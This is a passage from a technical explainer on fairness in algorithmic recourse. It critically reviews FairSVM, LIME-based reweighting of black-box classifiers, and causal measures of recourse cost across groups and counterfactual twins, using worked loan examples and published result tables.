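
*Reduction in the average recourse gap, from Gupta and colleagues.*

Accuracy fell by no more than 1% and sometimes rose slightly. The method worked as designed on the people used for training. On new people, the ones a lender will actually reject, the linear version removed 0% to 29% of the gap and the polynomial version removed 23% to 55%. For the German data with a linear kernel, Gupta and colleagues point out that the median gap fell, but outliers kept the mean unchanged.

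The difference between training and test results is expected with small samples. With 402 features and 800 training examples, many boundaries would give the two groups of rejected people in the training set equal averages, but few of them would do the same for other people. On the credit card data, which had five times as many people and only 13 features, the polynomial kernel closed 51% of the gap in training and 50% in testing. The test figures are also noisy because three of the four test sets had only 200 people, and the averages include only those who were rejected, split between two groups.

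Gupta and colleagues suggest that the polynomial kernel did better because it can reshape the boundary more freely. That is plausible, but the polynomial gaps are distances in the lifted space, so the two halves of the table measure slightly different things. The table also gives only percentages, and removing 55% of a tiny gap matters less than removing 29% of a large one.

### The 2022 rerun

In a 2022 conference paper, von Kügelgen and colleagues ran the original implementation on synthetic data as a comparison for their own causal methods. They generated 500 training examples at a time, with two groups, three features and roughly balanced outcomes, and measured accuracy on 3,000 new examples. The features had no influence on each other in one version, a linear influence in another and a non-linear influence in a third. They generated the outcomes in two ways, one suited to a linear kernel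 and one to a polynomial kernel. They measured the gap on 50 rejected people from each group, in units of the margin.

| Kernel | Links between features | Ordinary machine: accuracy | Gap | FairSVM: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 86.5% | 0.96 | 68.1% | 0.04 |
| Linear | Linear | 89.5% | 1.18 | 66.8% | 0.26 |
| Linear | Non-linear | 88.2% | 0.65 | 66.3% | 0.25 |
| Polynomial | None | 90.8% | 0.05 | 90.1% | 0.02 |
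| Polynomial | Linear | 91.1% | 0.07 | 90.7% | 0.06 |
| Polynomial | Non-linear | 90.6% | 0.04 | 90.3% | 0.37 |

*Results from von Kügelgen and colleagues. Both machines could use the group label as an input.*

With linear kernels, the gap shrank by 62% to 96%, but accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on a task where random guessing would be 50% accurate. With polynomial kernels, accuracy hardly changed, but the gap barely changed in two cases and grew ninefold in the third. On cost measures that account for causal links, FairSVM beat the ordinary support vector machines in some cases but not in others.

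### Why the two sets of results differ

The polynomial half of the rerun is a weak test of the method because there was no real gap to close. Von Kügelgen and colleagues made acceptance likely when a weighted sum of the features, $X_1 + 2X_2 + X_3$, was far from zero in either direction. Rejected people therefore fall in a middle band and can leave it on either side. In all three versions of the data, the two groups are also mirror images of each other around zero, so an accurate classifier rejects both at the same rate and at the same average distance from the boundary. The small gaps of the ordinary support vector machines are sampling noise, and FairSVM could keep its accuracy because it did not have to trade any for a smaller gap.

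In the linear half, outcomes depend on $X_1 - X_2 + X_3$, and both $X_1$ and $X_3$ are higher on average in one group. Two of the three features that predict the outcome therefore also separate the groups, which makes this half a real test and some loss of accuracy unavoidable. FairSVM's accuracy of 66% to 68% is close to what von Kügelgen and colleagues got from a support vector machine that could use only $X_2$, the one feature unrelated to group membership.

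A loss of 18 points was not. In the version with no links between features, the group difference adds exactly 1 to the sum for one group and subtracts 1 for the other. A linear classifier that uses the group label to cancel this shift gives both groups identical spreads of scores. Its gap is zero, both under Problem 1 and under the whole-group formula, and from the published equations its accuracy works out at about 78%. FairSVM had the group label and could have found this classifier, but it ended up 10 points lower. (Cancelling the shift amounts to a separate cut-off for each group, which many lenders could not lawfully use.)

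The relative weights on slack and on the gap probably explain part of the shortfall. The ordinary machine minimises $\tfrac12 w^\top w + \nu\sum\xi_i$, and in any one round, adding the penalty can raise that total by at most $\lambda$ times the reduction in $|u|$. Suppose the gap is one margin unit and $\lambda$ is 100, the highest value on the list. In the 2019 experiments slack had a weight of 10, so closing the gap could add up to roughly 10 units of slack, which is too little to do much harm to accuracy when spread over 800 people or more. Von Kügelgen and colleagues let cross-validation choose the weight on slack from 1, 10 and 100. At a weight of 1, closing the same gap could add up to roughly 100 units among 500 people, or 16 times as much per person. They do not report which weight was chosen.

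The rule for choosing settings also matters. Gupta and colleagues chose the settings that gave the smallest gap, ignoring accuracy. If the rerun did the same, it would have favoured a low slack penalty and a high $\lambda$ whenever reducing the gap conflicted with accuracy. A second version of the rerun, in which cross-validation also chose the kernel, produced results that look consistent with this. On the data for linear kernels with causal links, the gap fell to 0.00 and 0.01 while accuracy dropped to 60.5% and 57.6%.

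In the same version, on the data without links, FairSVM reached 86.4% accuracy with a gap of only 0.01, apparently the best result in either study. But most of the gap had probably closed only in the kernel's lifted space. Outcomes in these data are partly random, so no classifier can be right much more than 86.5% of the time. A classifier that close to the limit must make nearly the same decisions as the best straight boundary, and under that boundary rejected members of the two groups are about 0.6 and 1.05 away in the actual features. Von Kügelgen and colleagues caution that distances are not comparable across kernels, so they fixed the kernel in their main results.

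The data also partly explain why the accuracy losses in 2019 were mild. Of the 1,000 German borrowers, 700 are recorded as good customers, so a classifier that accepted everyone would be right 70% of the time. In Give Me Some Credit, it would be right about 93% of the time. When outcomes are this unbalanced, a boundary can move a long way before accuracy changes much. The 2019 linear classifiers also closed at most 29% of the gap on new applicants, so they gave up less accuracy than those in the rerun.

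## Reweighting the training data of a black-box model

FairSVM requires a formula for each person's distance from the boundary and a training problem to which a developer can add a penalty. Many classifiers have neither. A random forest, for example, combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts people through yes-or-no questions, such as whether their income is above $40,000. Its boundary is a jagged set of steps, and no formula gives the nearest point on it. Training also builds each tree one question at a time, so there is no single equation to which a developer can add a penalty on the recourse gap.

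Gupta and colleagues treat such a model as a black box, assuming only that a developer can query it and retrain it with a separate weight on each training example. They replace the exact distance with an estimate, and the penalty with a change in the weights. An outside auditor, who can usually query a model but not retrain it, could use only the distance estimate.

### Estimating distance with LIME

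The estimate comes from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain single predictions. LIME generates artificial examples, classifies them with the black box, and fits a simple linear model to the results, counting examples closer to the person in question more heavily. The linear model's weights indicate which features mattered for that person. Gupta and colleagues instead use the linear model to calculate distance, because its boundary is flat and the one-line distance formula applies.

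Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train the black box in the ordinary way, with a weight of 1 on everyone.
2. Draw artificial profiles from a normal distribution centred on the average profile in the data, and ask the black box to accept or reject each one.
3. For each person in the training data, pick the ten most important features and fit a linear classifier to the black box's answers, with nearby artificial profiles counting more.
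4. Compute the person's distance from that linear classifier's boundary, and average it over several sets of artificial profiles. (In the experiments, Gupta and colleagues drew five sets and kept the two that gave the most accurate approximations.)
5. Turn the distances into weights and retrain the black box.

Accepted people keep a weight of 1. If $\bar d(x_i)$ is the average estimated distance of a rejected person $i$, and $X^-$ is the set of all rejected people, that person's new weight is

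$$s(x_i) = \frac{\min_{x_l \in X^-} \bar d(x_l)}{\bar d(x_i)}.$$

The rejected person closest to the decision boundary therefore has a weight of 1, and everyone else's weight is inversely proportional to their distance from it. If three rejected people are 0.5, 1 and 2 from the boundary, their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

Training minimises the weighted sum of errors, so a mistake about the third person now counts a quarter as much as before. Suppose that tilting a lender's straight boundary would accept three more people who repaid, all just short of acceptance and with weights close to 1, and eight distant people who defaulted, each with a weight of 0.25. Without the weights, the tilt corrects three errors and adds eight, so training would not make it. With them, it removes about 3 from the weighted sum and adds 2, so the boundary moves towards the distant people.

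Gupta and colleagues retrain the model once, whereas FairSVM retrains until its predictions stabilise. Their procedure has no counterpart to $\lambda$, so a developer who finds the remaining gap too large has no parameter to increase.

### What the weights can and cannot move

Gupta and colleagues describe the idea as giving lower weights to groups that are farther from the boundary, but the formula contains no group label. A developer therefore needs to know people's groups only to measure the gap. The drawback is that retraining narrows the gap only if the most distant people belong mostly to the worse-off group.

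Suppose three rejected men are 0.5, 0.5 and 5 from the boundary, an average of 2, and three rejected women are all 2.5 away, so the women are worse off by 0.5 on average. The farthest man gets a weight of 0.1 and each woman gets 0.2, so the formula favours him over them. If retraining brought him to a distance of 3 and the women to 2, no one would be farther from the boundary than before, but the average would be 1.33 for men and 2 for women, and the gap would grow to 0.67.

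The formula also ignores whether a rejected person was qualified. In training, a rejected person who defaulted helps keep the boundary away from them, while one who repaid, and so was wrongly rejected, helps move it towards them. Lowering either person's weight weakens their effect. A wrongly rejected person at a distance of 2 in the earlier example counts only a quarter as much as before, so the retrained model is penalised less for repeating the mistake. Barrainkua and colleagues later raised the weights of qualified people who are rejected instead.

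The weights should have no effect on a sufficiently flexible model with plenty of data, because two people with the same profile get the same weight, whatever their outcomes. If ten applicants share a profile, and eight defaulted and two repaid, a weight of 0.25 reduces the counts to 2 defaults and 0.5 repayments. The ratio is still four to one, so a model that can decide each profile separately still rejects all ten. The boundary moves only if the model is too rigid to do this or there is too little data. In the example of the tilting boundary, the boundary was straight, so the lender had to treat near and distant applicants together.

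Rigidity isn't always enough either. With a single feature, such as income, the boundary can reach the distant people only by passing the near ones, who have the highest weights. Gupta and colleagues expect the boundary to move closer to the distant people while staying about where it was for the near ones, which is possible only if the two sets of people are in different parts of feature space.

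Research on neural networks suggests that the effect of weights can also wear off. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) describes experiments that weighted one class of training examples up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights moved the decision boundary early in training, but for most ratios the effect disappeared after enough passes through the data, unless training used techniques such as early stopping. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading in a model trained to tell cats from dogs. These weights depended on class rather than distance, and the 2019 experiments included no neural networks. But a lender who applied the method to a neural network might find that the gap returns as training continues.

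The rejected person nearest the boundary has a large influence on everyone else's weight. If a fourth person were 0.05 from the boundary in the earlier example, the weights of the other three would fall from 1, 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. With hundreds of rejected people, someone will usually be very close to the boundary, so most of the others may have almost no weight. The retrained model then learns mainly from people the first model accepted, most of whom were good cases, and a rigid model may accept far more people as a result.

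### The 2019 results

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 people from each of the four data sets they had used for the support vector machine. The classifiers were a random forest with trees at most four questions deep, a logistic regression, and AdaBoost, which builds a sequence of simple rules, each trained with more weight on the examples that earlier rules got wrong. They ran the procedure ten times for each combination of classifier and data set.

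| Data set | Random forest, training | Random forest, test | Logistic regression, training | Logistic regression, test | AdaBoost, training | AdaBoost, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 41% | 99% | 90% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| German credit | 64% | 42% | 8% | 53% | 37% | 60% |
| ProPublica | 59% | 43% | 29% | 52% | 49% | 56% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 83% | 70% | 20% | 100% | 66% | 14% |

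*Reduction in the average recourse gap after reweighting, from Gupta and colleagues.*

On people the models had not seen, the gap fell by between 14% and 100%, and by more than half in nine of the twelve cases. These reductions are larger than those the support vector machine achieved on new people. Accuracy usually fell by no more than 2%. The exceptions were falls of 6% in training for logistic regression on the German data, about 7% in testing and 5% in training on the ProPublica data, and about 7% in both on Give Me Some Credit.

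In eight of the twelve cases, the gap fell more on the test set than on the training set, although the method set its weights using only the training set. The most extreme case is logistic regression on Give Me Some Credit, where the gap fell by 20% in training and 100% in testing. The larger reductions on the test set suggest that much of the measured change is noise.

If Gupta and colleagues split these samples 80/20 as before, the test sets were again small. Suppose a model rejects 15 women and 35 men in a test set of 200. If both groups have the same true average distance and individual distances have a standard deviation of 1, the measured gap would still be about 0.25 on average, because the means of small samples differ by chance and the gap is an absolute value. Any change that halves everyone's distance also halves this spurious gap.

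A model can also shrink the gap by accepting almost everyone. About 78% of the customers in the credit card data did not default, so a model could do this on these data and lose only a few points of accuracy. The paper does not report acceptance rates before and after reweighting, so the 95% to 100% reductions in the gap could mean that the boundary moved closer to the worse-off group or that few rejected people were left to compare.

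The accuracy loss on Give Me Some Credit is harder to explain. A classifier that accepted everyone would be wrong about only 7% of these borrowers, so making a model more lenient should reduce its accuracy very little. Gupta and colleagues may have balanced the sample between good and bad borrowers, which would make the loss less surprising. Or they may have coded financial distress, the outcome in the original data, as +1. The "rejected" people would then be the borrowers expected to avoid financial distress, and the table would report distances for the wrong group. The paper does not specify the coding for this data set.

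### How far to trust the estimated distance

Every figure in the table depends on LIME, which also produced the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to a given person, there may be no faithful linear explanation of its decision. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the artificial examples and reporting the result to users. Gupta and colleagues do not report this fit or compare LIME's distances for logistic regression with those from the exact formula, which was available.

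Limiting the linear model to ten features can distort the distance even when the model is otherwise right. The loan applicant from earlier was 1.8 points short of acceptance, and her distance was 0.94 using all four features. If the approximation dropped one of the two account features but kept the same shortfall, her distance would be $1.8/\sqrt{2.64} \approx 1.11$. The limit removes nothing from Give Me Some Credit, which has only ten features, but the German data have 59 and the ProPublica data have 402.

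Drawing the artificial profiles from around the average of the data also leaves few of them near an unusual person. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) studied LIME with this kind of sampling on a random forest whose boundary curves between two crescent-shaped clusters. For three people in different places, LIME drew lines with similar slopes, although the real boundaries near them ran in different directions. The lines followed the overall shape of the boundary more than the part closest to each person, and the closest part determines the cost of recourse.

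Laugel and colleagues then scored how well the linear model matched the black box in a small area around each person, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a credit data set, LIME scored 0.67. An alternative that searches for the nearest point on the real boundary and samples around it scored 0.85.

These errors can make recourse advice fail. Several research groups have used LIME's linear model to find the lowest-cost action for each rejected person, then checked whether the real model would accept the person afterwards. If it would not, LIME's boundary was in the wrong place. In *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020), when the black box was a neural network, this advice worked for 99.67% of people in a criminal justice data set and for nobody in a credit data set. With boosted trees, which are related to AdaBoost, the figures were 21.57% and 8%. The same search worked for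 everyone when the model was a linear support vector machine, which needed no approximation.

*Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (2023) reports a success rate of only 3% for a neural network on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. Much of that failure probably comes from limits on which features people could change, since the rate was only 17% even for logistic regression, where the search could use the real decision boundary.

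Newer work has found the same unevenness. Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari (2024), in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, measured how closely LIME fits neural networks on three data sets. Its average fidelity was 0.93 on synthetic data, 0.54 on small business loans and 0.02 on a version of the German credit data. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *RecourseBench*, tested Kayastha and colleagues' method on criminal justice data. Its advice worked for every person under a linear model and for none under a neural network. Two other methods based on local approximations succeeded for 88% and 100% of people under the same network, so the approach can work if the approximation is good.

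Retraining a model can change how well LIME approximates it. *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse* (2020) describes a different way of training models to offer more recourse, and attributes its poor results with LIME partly to the training, which made the models less linear. Something similar could happen with the 2019 method. It computes the gaps before and after reweighting from approximations of two different models, so a change in how well LIME fits could look like a change in recourse.

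A developer could avoid linear approximations by searching directly for the nearest accepted profile. But Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) found in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that recourse audits based on local search can be misled too.

The most serious problem for comparing groups is that LIME may fit one group better than another. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often LIME's linear models agreed with the black box for different groups. The rate of agreement differed between women and men by about 21 percentage points for a neural network predicting income, but by about 2 points for a logistic regression on the same data. For a neural network on criminal justice data split by race, the difference was also about 2 points, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the data. Using fewer features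 tended to make the differences larger.

An example in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (2021) shows how LIME's distance estimates can hide a recourse gap. A black box accepts members of one group when a feature is above 6 and members of another when it is above 5. If the groups are the same size, LIME places a single boundary at about 5.5, which is wrong for both. If one rejected person from each group has a value of 4, their true distances from the boundary are 2 and 1, but LIME estimates 1.5 for both. The measured gap between them is zero, and the reweighting formula gives them equal weights.

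## Cost when changing one feature changes others

Even an exact distance to the decision boundary gives the wrong cost of recourse if changing one feature also changes others, as with the earlier loan applicant who saves 30% of any raise. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that such links are normal, so the 2019 measure generally gets both the cost of recourse and the gap between groups wrong. They replace distance with the cost of acting in a causal model and propose two fairness criteria based on it, one for groups and one for individuals.

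### A small causal model

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each feature, that say how the feature is produced by its direct causes and by a background variable. The background variable stands for everything about the person that the model leaves out. For that applicant, who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, the equations could be, in thousands of dollars,

$$X_1 := 5A + U_1, \qquad X_2 := 0.3\,X_1 + U_2.$$

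$X_1$ is salary, $X_2$ is the bank balance, and $A$ is 0 for women and 1 for men. The savings equation and the lender's rule, which accepts anyone with $X_1 + 5X_2 \ge 225$, come from Karimi and colleagues. The $5,000 effect of sex on salary is an addition for illustration. The variables to the right of := affect the one on the left, so a raise increases savings but extra savings don't increase pay.

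An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others in place. To predict its effect on a particular person, Karimi and colleagues use a three-step method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. **Abduction** works out the person's background variables from their profile. For the applicant, $U_1 = 75$ and $U_2 = 25 - 22.5 = 2.5$.
2. **Action** replaces the equation for the feature the person changes. If she gets a raise of $10,000, the salary equation becomes $X_1 := 85$.
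3. **Prediction** recomputes everything else. Her balance becomes $25.5 + 2.5 = 28$, and her total is $85 + 140 = 225$, so the lender accepts her.

The same steps can change a person's protected attribute while keeping their background variables fixed, which produces their counterfactual twin. Setting $A$ to 1 gives the applicant a male twin with a salary of 80, a balance of 26.5 and a total of 212.5. The lender rejects him too. Every extra $1,000 of salary adds 2.5 to the total once savings rise in response, so he needs a raise of $5,000 and she needs one of $10,000.

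A causal model also separates features that can't change from features that people can change only indirectly. For example, nobody can set their own credit score, but paying off a debt changes it. Karimi and colleagues point out that the form of an action also matters. If the applicant borrows $5,000 from her family, she will presumably keep saving 30% of her pay, so the action should add $5,000 to the savings equation rather than replace the equation.

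In tests, ignoring the causal links between features made recourse look harder than it was. For example, a 32-year-old man in the German credit data wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months. The distance-based method recommended that he wait until he was 38. The causal method recommended that he wait one year and borrow $800 less, which according to the fitted model would also shorten the loan to 22 months. The estimated effort was 42% lower. Across 50 rejected people, the distance-based recommendations required 39% more effort on average than the causal ones when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

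Links between features can lower individuals' costs without changing the comparison between groups. If the classifier and the links are linear, the links are the same for everyone, and everyone can change the same features, then a given amount of effort raises everyone's score by the same amount. The links therefore divide all costs by the same factor, and the ratio between the two groups' average costs stays the same. The comparison can reverse only if the links are nonlinear or differ between groups, as in the earlier case of a group that could save only 10% of a raise, or if some people can't take the same actions.

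### Parity for groups and for individuals

The causal cost of recourse for a person with profile $v$ is the cost of the cheapest available action that leads to acceptance once its effects on other features are counted. Write this cost as $r(v)$ and the average over a group's rejected members as $r(G_a^-)$. The group-level criterion of von Kügelgen and colleagues is Gupta and colleagues' criterion with the new cost put in. It requires

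$$\Delta_{\text{cost}} = \max_{a,a'} \left| r(G_a^-) - r(G_{a'}^-) \right|$$

to be zero, where the maximum runs over all pairs of groups.

Averages can hide discrimination that favours some members of a group and harms others. The individual-level criterion therefore requires that each person's cost would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Writing $v_a$ for the person's twin in group $a$, the quantity that has to be zero is

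$$\Delta_{\text{ind}} = \max_{a,\,v} \left| r(v) - r(v_a) \right|.$$

For the applicant and her twin, the difference is $5,000 of salary.

A two-line model proves that group parity does not guarantee individual parity. Let $U_A$ and $U_X$ be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let

$$A := U_A, \qquad X := A\,U_X + (1-A)(1-U_X).$$

The classifier accepts people with $X = 1$. The feature $X$ equals the coin flip $U_X$ in group 1 and the opposite value in group 0. Half of each group has $X = 0$, and all of these people are equally far from the boundary, so the distance gap is zero. The causal gap is also zero because there is no other feature for $X$ to affect. But changing a person's group while keeping $U_X$ fixed would change their $X$. Every rejected person would have been accepted in the other group, with no recourse cost, so the classifier violates the individual criterion as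 badly as possible.

Individual parity implies group parity, at least in a large population where background variables have the same distribution in every group, as the paper's causal models assume. Each rejected person then has a twin in the other group whom the lender also rejects and who faces the same cost, so the rejected members of the two groups have the same distribution of costs.

### Using only features the group does not affect

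Gupta and colleagues added their criterion to the training problem, but von Kügelgen and colleagues doubt that this would work for causal cost. Finding the lowest-cost action means choosing which set of features to act on, and the number of possible sets grows from seven with three features to more than a million with twenty. Nobody has an easy way to turn that search into a smooth penalty.

Individual parity holds if two conditions are met. The classifier must use only features that the protected attribute does not cause, directly or through other features. Each person and their twin, the same person had they belonged to a different group, must also have the same actions open to them at the same costs. Changing a person's group then does not change the classifier's inputs, so any given action produces the same inputs for the person and the twin. Since both can take the same actions at the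 same cost, the lowest-cost action that works is the same for both. A developer needs to know only which features cause which, not the equations relating them.

The first part of the condition can exclude most of the useful data, because sex, age and ethnicity affect so much else. The lender in the worked model would have to drop both salary and savings. The second part can fail for reasons unrelated to the lender. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give the example of a protected group that the law bars from a particular job, or that people discourage from applying for a certification.

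A lender could recover some of that information by using the background variables. The applicant and her twin both have $U_1 = 75$ and $U_2 = 2.5$, so a rule based on these numbers would treat them alike. The lender would have to infer the numbers from her profile, and the inference is only as good as the equations. The rule also has a drawback for the applicant that the paper does not dwell on. She can't improve her position by getting a raise, because the lender scores the part of her salary that the model attributes to her background, and von Kügelgen and colleagues treat background variables as fixed in their experiments. If a linear classifier weights three features equally and a person can act on only one of them, the cost of recourse for any given shortfall is $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73) times what it would be if they could act on all three.

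### The simulations

Von Kügelgen and colleagues compared these approaches on the synthetic data they used to rerun FairSVM. For each rejected person, they tried a grid of possible changes to every combination of features, predicted the effects with a causal model estimated from the data, and kept the change that reversed the rejection with the least effort. They counted only the deliberate changes as effort. The table gives the results for the data with linear outcomes, under three versions of the links between features.

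| Support vector machine | No links: group gap | Largest twin difference | Linear links: group gap | Largest twin difference | Non-linear links: group gap | Largest twin difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features and group label | 0.40 | 1.63 | 0.44 | 2.11 | 0.27 | 2.32 |
| FairSVM | 0.28 | 1.36 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 1.50 |
| Only features the group does not affect | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
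| Those features plus background variables | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

*Causal cost of recourse, from von Kügelgen and colleagues. The group gap is the difference between the average costs of 50 rejected people from each group.*

FairSVM lowered the gap in causal cost in all three versions, but by less than it lowered the gap in distance. In the version where no feature affects another, it cut the gap in distance by 96% but the gap in causal cost by only 30%. The two measures should agree in that version, since causal cost is then just distance. For logistic regression they were close, at 0.48 and 0.50.

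The most likely reason for the disagreement is that distances for support vector machines are measured in units of the margin, which FairSVM can widen without bringing anyone closer to acceptance. When cross-validation also chose the kernel, FairSVM almost closed the distance gap, but the causal gaps under the true model were 0.20, 0.33 and 0.13. In the version with non-linear links, the ordinary support vector machine's causal gap was only 0.08. FairSVM also left large differences between people and their twins, despite its loss of accuracy.

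Removing the group label from the support vector machine's inputs slightly increased all three causal gaps, to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.29.

Both approaches based on the sufficient condition reduced the largest twin difference to exactly zero, as the proof guarantees. Using only the feature that the group does not affect reduced accuracy from 86–90% to 65–67%. On the data with non-linear outcomes, accuracy fell from about 91% to 58–67%. Adding the background variables restored accuracy almost completely, to 86.5% without links and 89.6% with linear links. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call these figures an upper bound because they gave the classifier the true background variables, which a real developer would have to infer.

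Even as an upper bound, the figures look too high. The outcomes depend partly on group, through the features that group affects, and the background variables of those features contain no information about group. The published equations imply that a classifier without that information can be right at most about 78% of the time in the version without links and about 80% with linear links. The group gaps of 0.58 and 0.70 don't fit either, because individual parity should make the true gap zero, and chance would typically produce a gap of only about 0.2 in samples of 50 people. If a classifier used each person's group, and rejected applicants could change only the one feature that group doesn't affect, the gap would be about 0.74 without links.

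This may be because the program counted the group variable's background term among the inputs. The classifier would then have access to everyone's group, but the comparison with twins wouldn't detect this, because it holds all background terms fixed. Whatever the cause, these results don't show that a developer can achieve individual parity without losing accuracy.

### The Adult case study

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also measured recourse in the Adult data set, more than 45,000 American census records that researchers use to predict whether someone has a high income. They took the causal graph, which shows what causes what, from earlier work and fitted the equations with neural networks. The classifier was a non-linear logistic regression with an accuracy of 78.4%. It did not use the three protected attributes, which were sex, nationality (American or not) and age (under 38, or 38 and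 over). People could change their education, occupation, type of employer and weekly hours, but not their marital status.

They sampled ten rejected people from each of the eight groups defined by the three attributes, and computed the costs for each person and their seven twins. The largest gaps between groups were 0.89 in distance and 33.32 in causal cost.

The two numbers are in different units and compare different pairs of groups. Older non-American women are the worse-off group under both measures, but the largest gap is with older American men when measured by distance and with older American women when measured by causal cost. An auditor who relied on distance would see a disparity that mixes sex and nationality, whereas the largest gap in causal cost is by nationality, among women of the same age band.

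On average, a person's cost differed from a twin's by 24.32. The largest difference, 61.53, was for an older non-American woman, married, with a high-school education, who worked 25 hours a week in sales. Her lowest-cost way to get a favourable prediction was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67.0. Her twin as an older American man had more education and worked about 36 hours a week. He needed a professional degree, at a cost of 5.5.

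These costs are in raw units. Going from 25 to 92 hours a week counts as 67, and moving up five or six levels of education counts as about 5.5, so one hour a week counts as much as one level of schooling. All four non-American profiles in this comparison need a 92-hour week, at costs between 61.7 and 68.0, while three of the four American profiles need a degree, at costs between 5.5 and 6.4. The gap therefore depends mostly on whose lowest-cost action involves changing hours.

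Dividing each change by the range of its feature, as Karimi and colleagues do, would give the woman a cost of about 0.7 and her twin a little under 0.4. Her cost would still be higher, but about twice his instead of twelve times. Causal models account for the links between features, but they don't show how to weigh hours against degrees. The study had ten people per group and used an action that almost nobody could carry out, so it is best read as showing that the choice of measure can change an audit's findings.

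### Similar people instead of twins

If the twin is already accepted, the twin's cost is zero, so the individual criterion counts the person's whole cost as unfair recourse, although the unfairness lies in the decision. Raimondi, Lawrence and Chockler (2022) also found, in *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse*, that these people tend to need the smallest changes to be accepted. They are usually close to the decision boundary, which is why a change of group is enough to move them across it.

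Raimondi and colleagues instead compare people with real neighbours, following situation testing, a legal technique for detecting discrimination. For each rejected person, their method finds similar people in that person's own group and in the other group, then computes the average causal cost of recourse for the rejected people in each set. Effort is equal if the ratio of the two averages is 1. The method also compares the share of each set for whom any recourse exists. This shows when many members of one group have no way to be accepted, which the average costs leave out.

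They tested the idea on 1,000 synthetic people, varying how strongly group membership affected one of two features. With no effect, the two groups faced equal costs. With a strong effect, the protected group faced about 1.5 times the other group's cost within the nearest fifth of the data, and about twice the cost over the whole data set. In the German credit data, with sex as the protected attribute, the cost ratio was about 3 within the nearest fifth and 1.3 overall, so a lender who looked only at the overall figure would have missed most of the disparity. They allowed nearly unrestricted changes to features, which gave everyone some recourse, so the experiments did not test the comparison of the share of each group that has recourse.

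Matching on features can also hide a disparity that the twin criterion detects. The woman in the worked model earns $75,000 and needs a raise of $10,000. A man with the same salary and savings needs the same raise, so comparing her with him shows equal effort. Her twin would have earned $80,000, because sex affects pay in the model. The right comparison depends on whether the lender should answer for the effect of sex on salary or only for how it treats people with equal salaries.

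### Advice that works for every twin

Ehyaei, Karimi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Robustness Implies Fairness in Causal Algorithmic Recourse* that individual parity holds only if the protected attribute's total effect on the score is zero, given linear links, a linear classifier and an attribute that people can't change. In the worked model, being a man adds $5,000 to salary and $1,500 to savings, which adds 12.5 to the total. The lender could meet the condition by ignoring both features, or by subtracting 12.5 from every man's total, which uses group membership openly.

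One approach leaves the classifier alone and changes the definition of recourse. An action counts only if it would get the person and all their twins accepted. Everyone then has the cost of their worst-off twin, so twins have equal costs by definition.

The proof links fairness to robustness. Robust methods allow for small errors in a person's data by looking for an action that succeeds for every profile within a small radius of that person. Ehyaei and colleagues set the distance between values of the protected attribute to zero, so a person's twins fall within any radius, however small. Robust advice is therefore fair to twins.

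In simulations, the largest difference in cost between twins under ordinary recourse was between 0.55 and 3.4 times the average cost, depending on the data and classifier. Under the new definition it was zero every time. In income records of more than 195,000 Californians, women tended to face a harder path to a high income than their male twins, although similar shares of women and men had high incomes.

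The zero can be reached without reducing anyone's burden. In the worked model, the woman still needs a raise of $10,000. Her male twin would now be advised to get the same raise, but he could ignore that advice because the lender would accept him after a raise of $5,000. In 2019, Gupta and colleagues rejected equalising the advice for this reason. The guarantee that suitable advice exists also excludes people whose twins would get a different decision, meaning those for whom group membership alone decides the outcome.

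### Keeping the protected attribute fixed

Every method so far that uses twins requires imagining a person with a different sex, nationality or race. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, doubt that this always makes sense. An intervention changes one variable and leaves the equations for all the others unchanged. But in census data, race, ethnicity and birthplace partly define one another, so it's unclear what changing only someone's race would mean.

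Backtracking counterfactuals keep all the equations and the protected attribute as they are and identify different background conditions that would explain a different outcome. For the applicant, this means finding values of $U_1$ and $U_2$ that would have led the lender to accept her as a woman. One answer is $U_1 = 85$, which gives a salary of $85,000 and savings of $28,000. There are many others, so the method needs a probability distribution over the alternatives. It also holds fixed the conditions a person can't change.

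Bynum and colleagues define a person's opportunity as the distribution of changeable features among the versions of that person who are accepted. The required effort is the difference between this distribution and the person's current features, measured by a cost function that the auditor chooses. A classifier satisfies group-level equality of effort if the required effort is the same for every group. This comparison does not use twins.

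They applied this to simulated hiring data in which age group was the protected attribute. Changing an outcome was typically harder for one age group than for the other, whether or not the groups had equal qualifications. When the groups differed on one qualification, no classifier offered equal opportunity, and even random decisions did not, because the difference exists before the decision and no classifier can remove it.

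In data on American law students, the result depended on what counted as opportunity. When entrance exam scores counted as opportunity, none of four predictors passed, including a random one and one built to satisfy counterfactual fairness. An auditor therefore has to decide which differences between groups are acceptable before using the method. The method also measures effort as a distance between distributions, so it has the same problem with units as the other measures.

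### Where the causal model comes from

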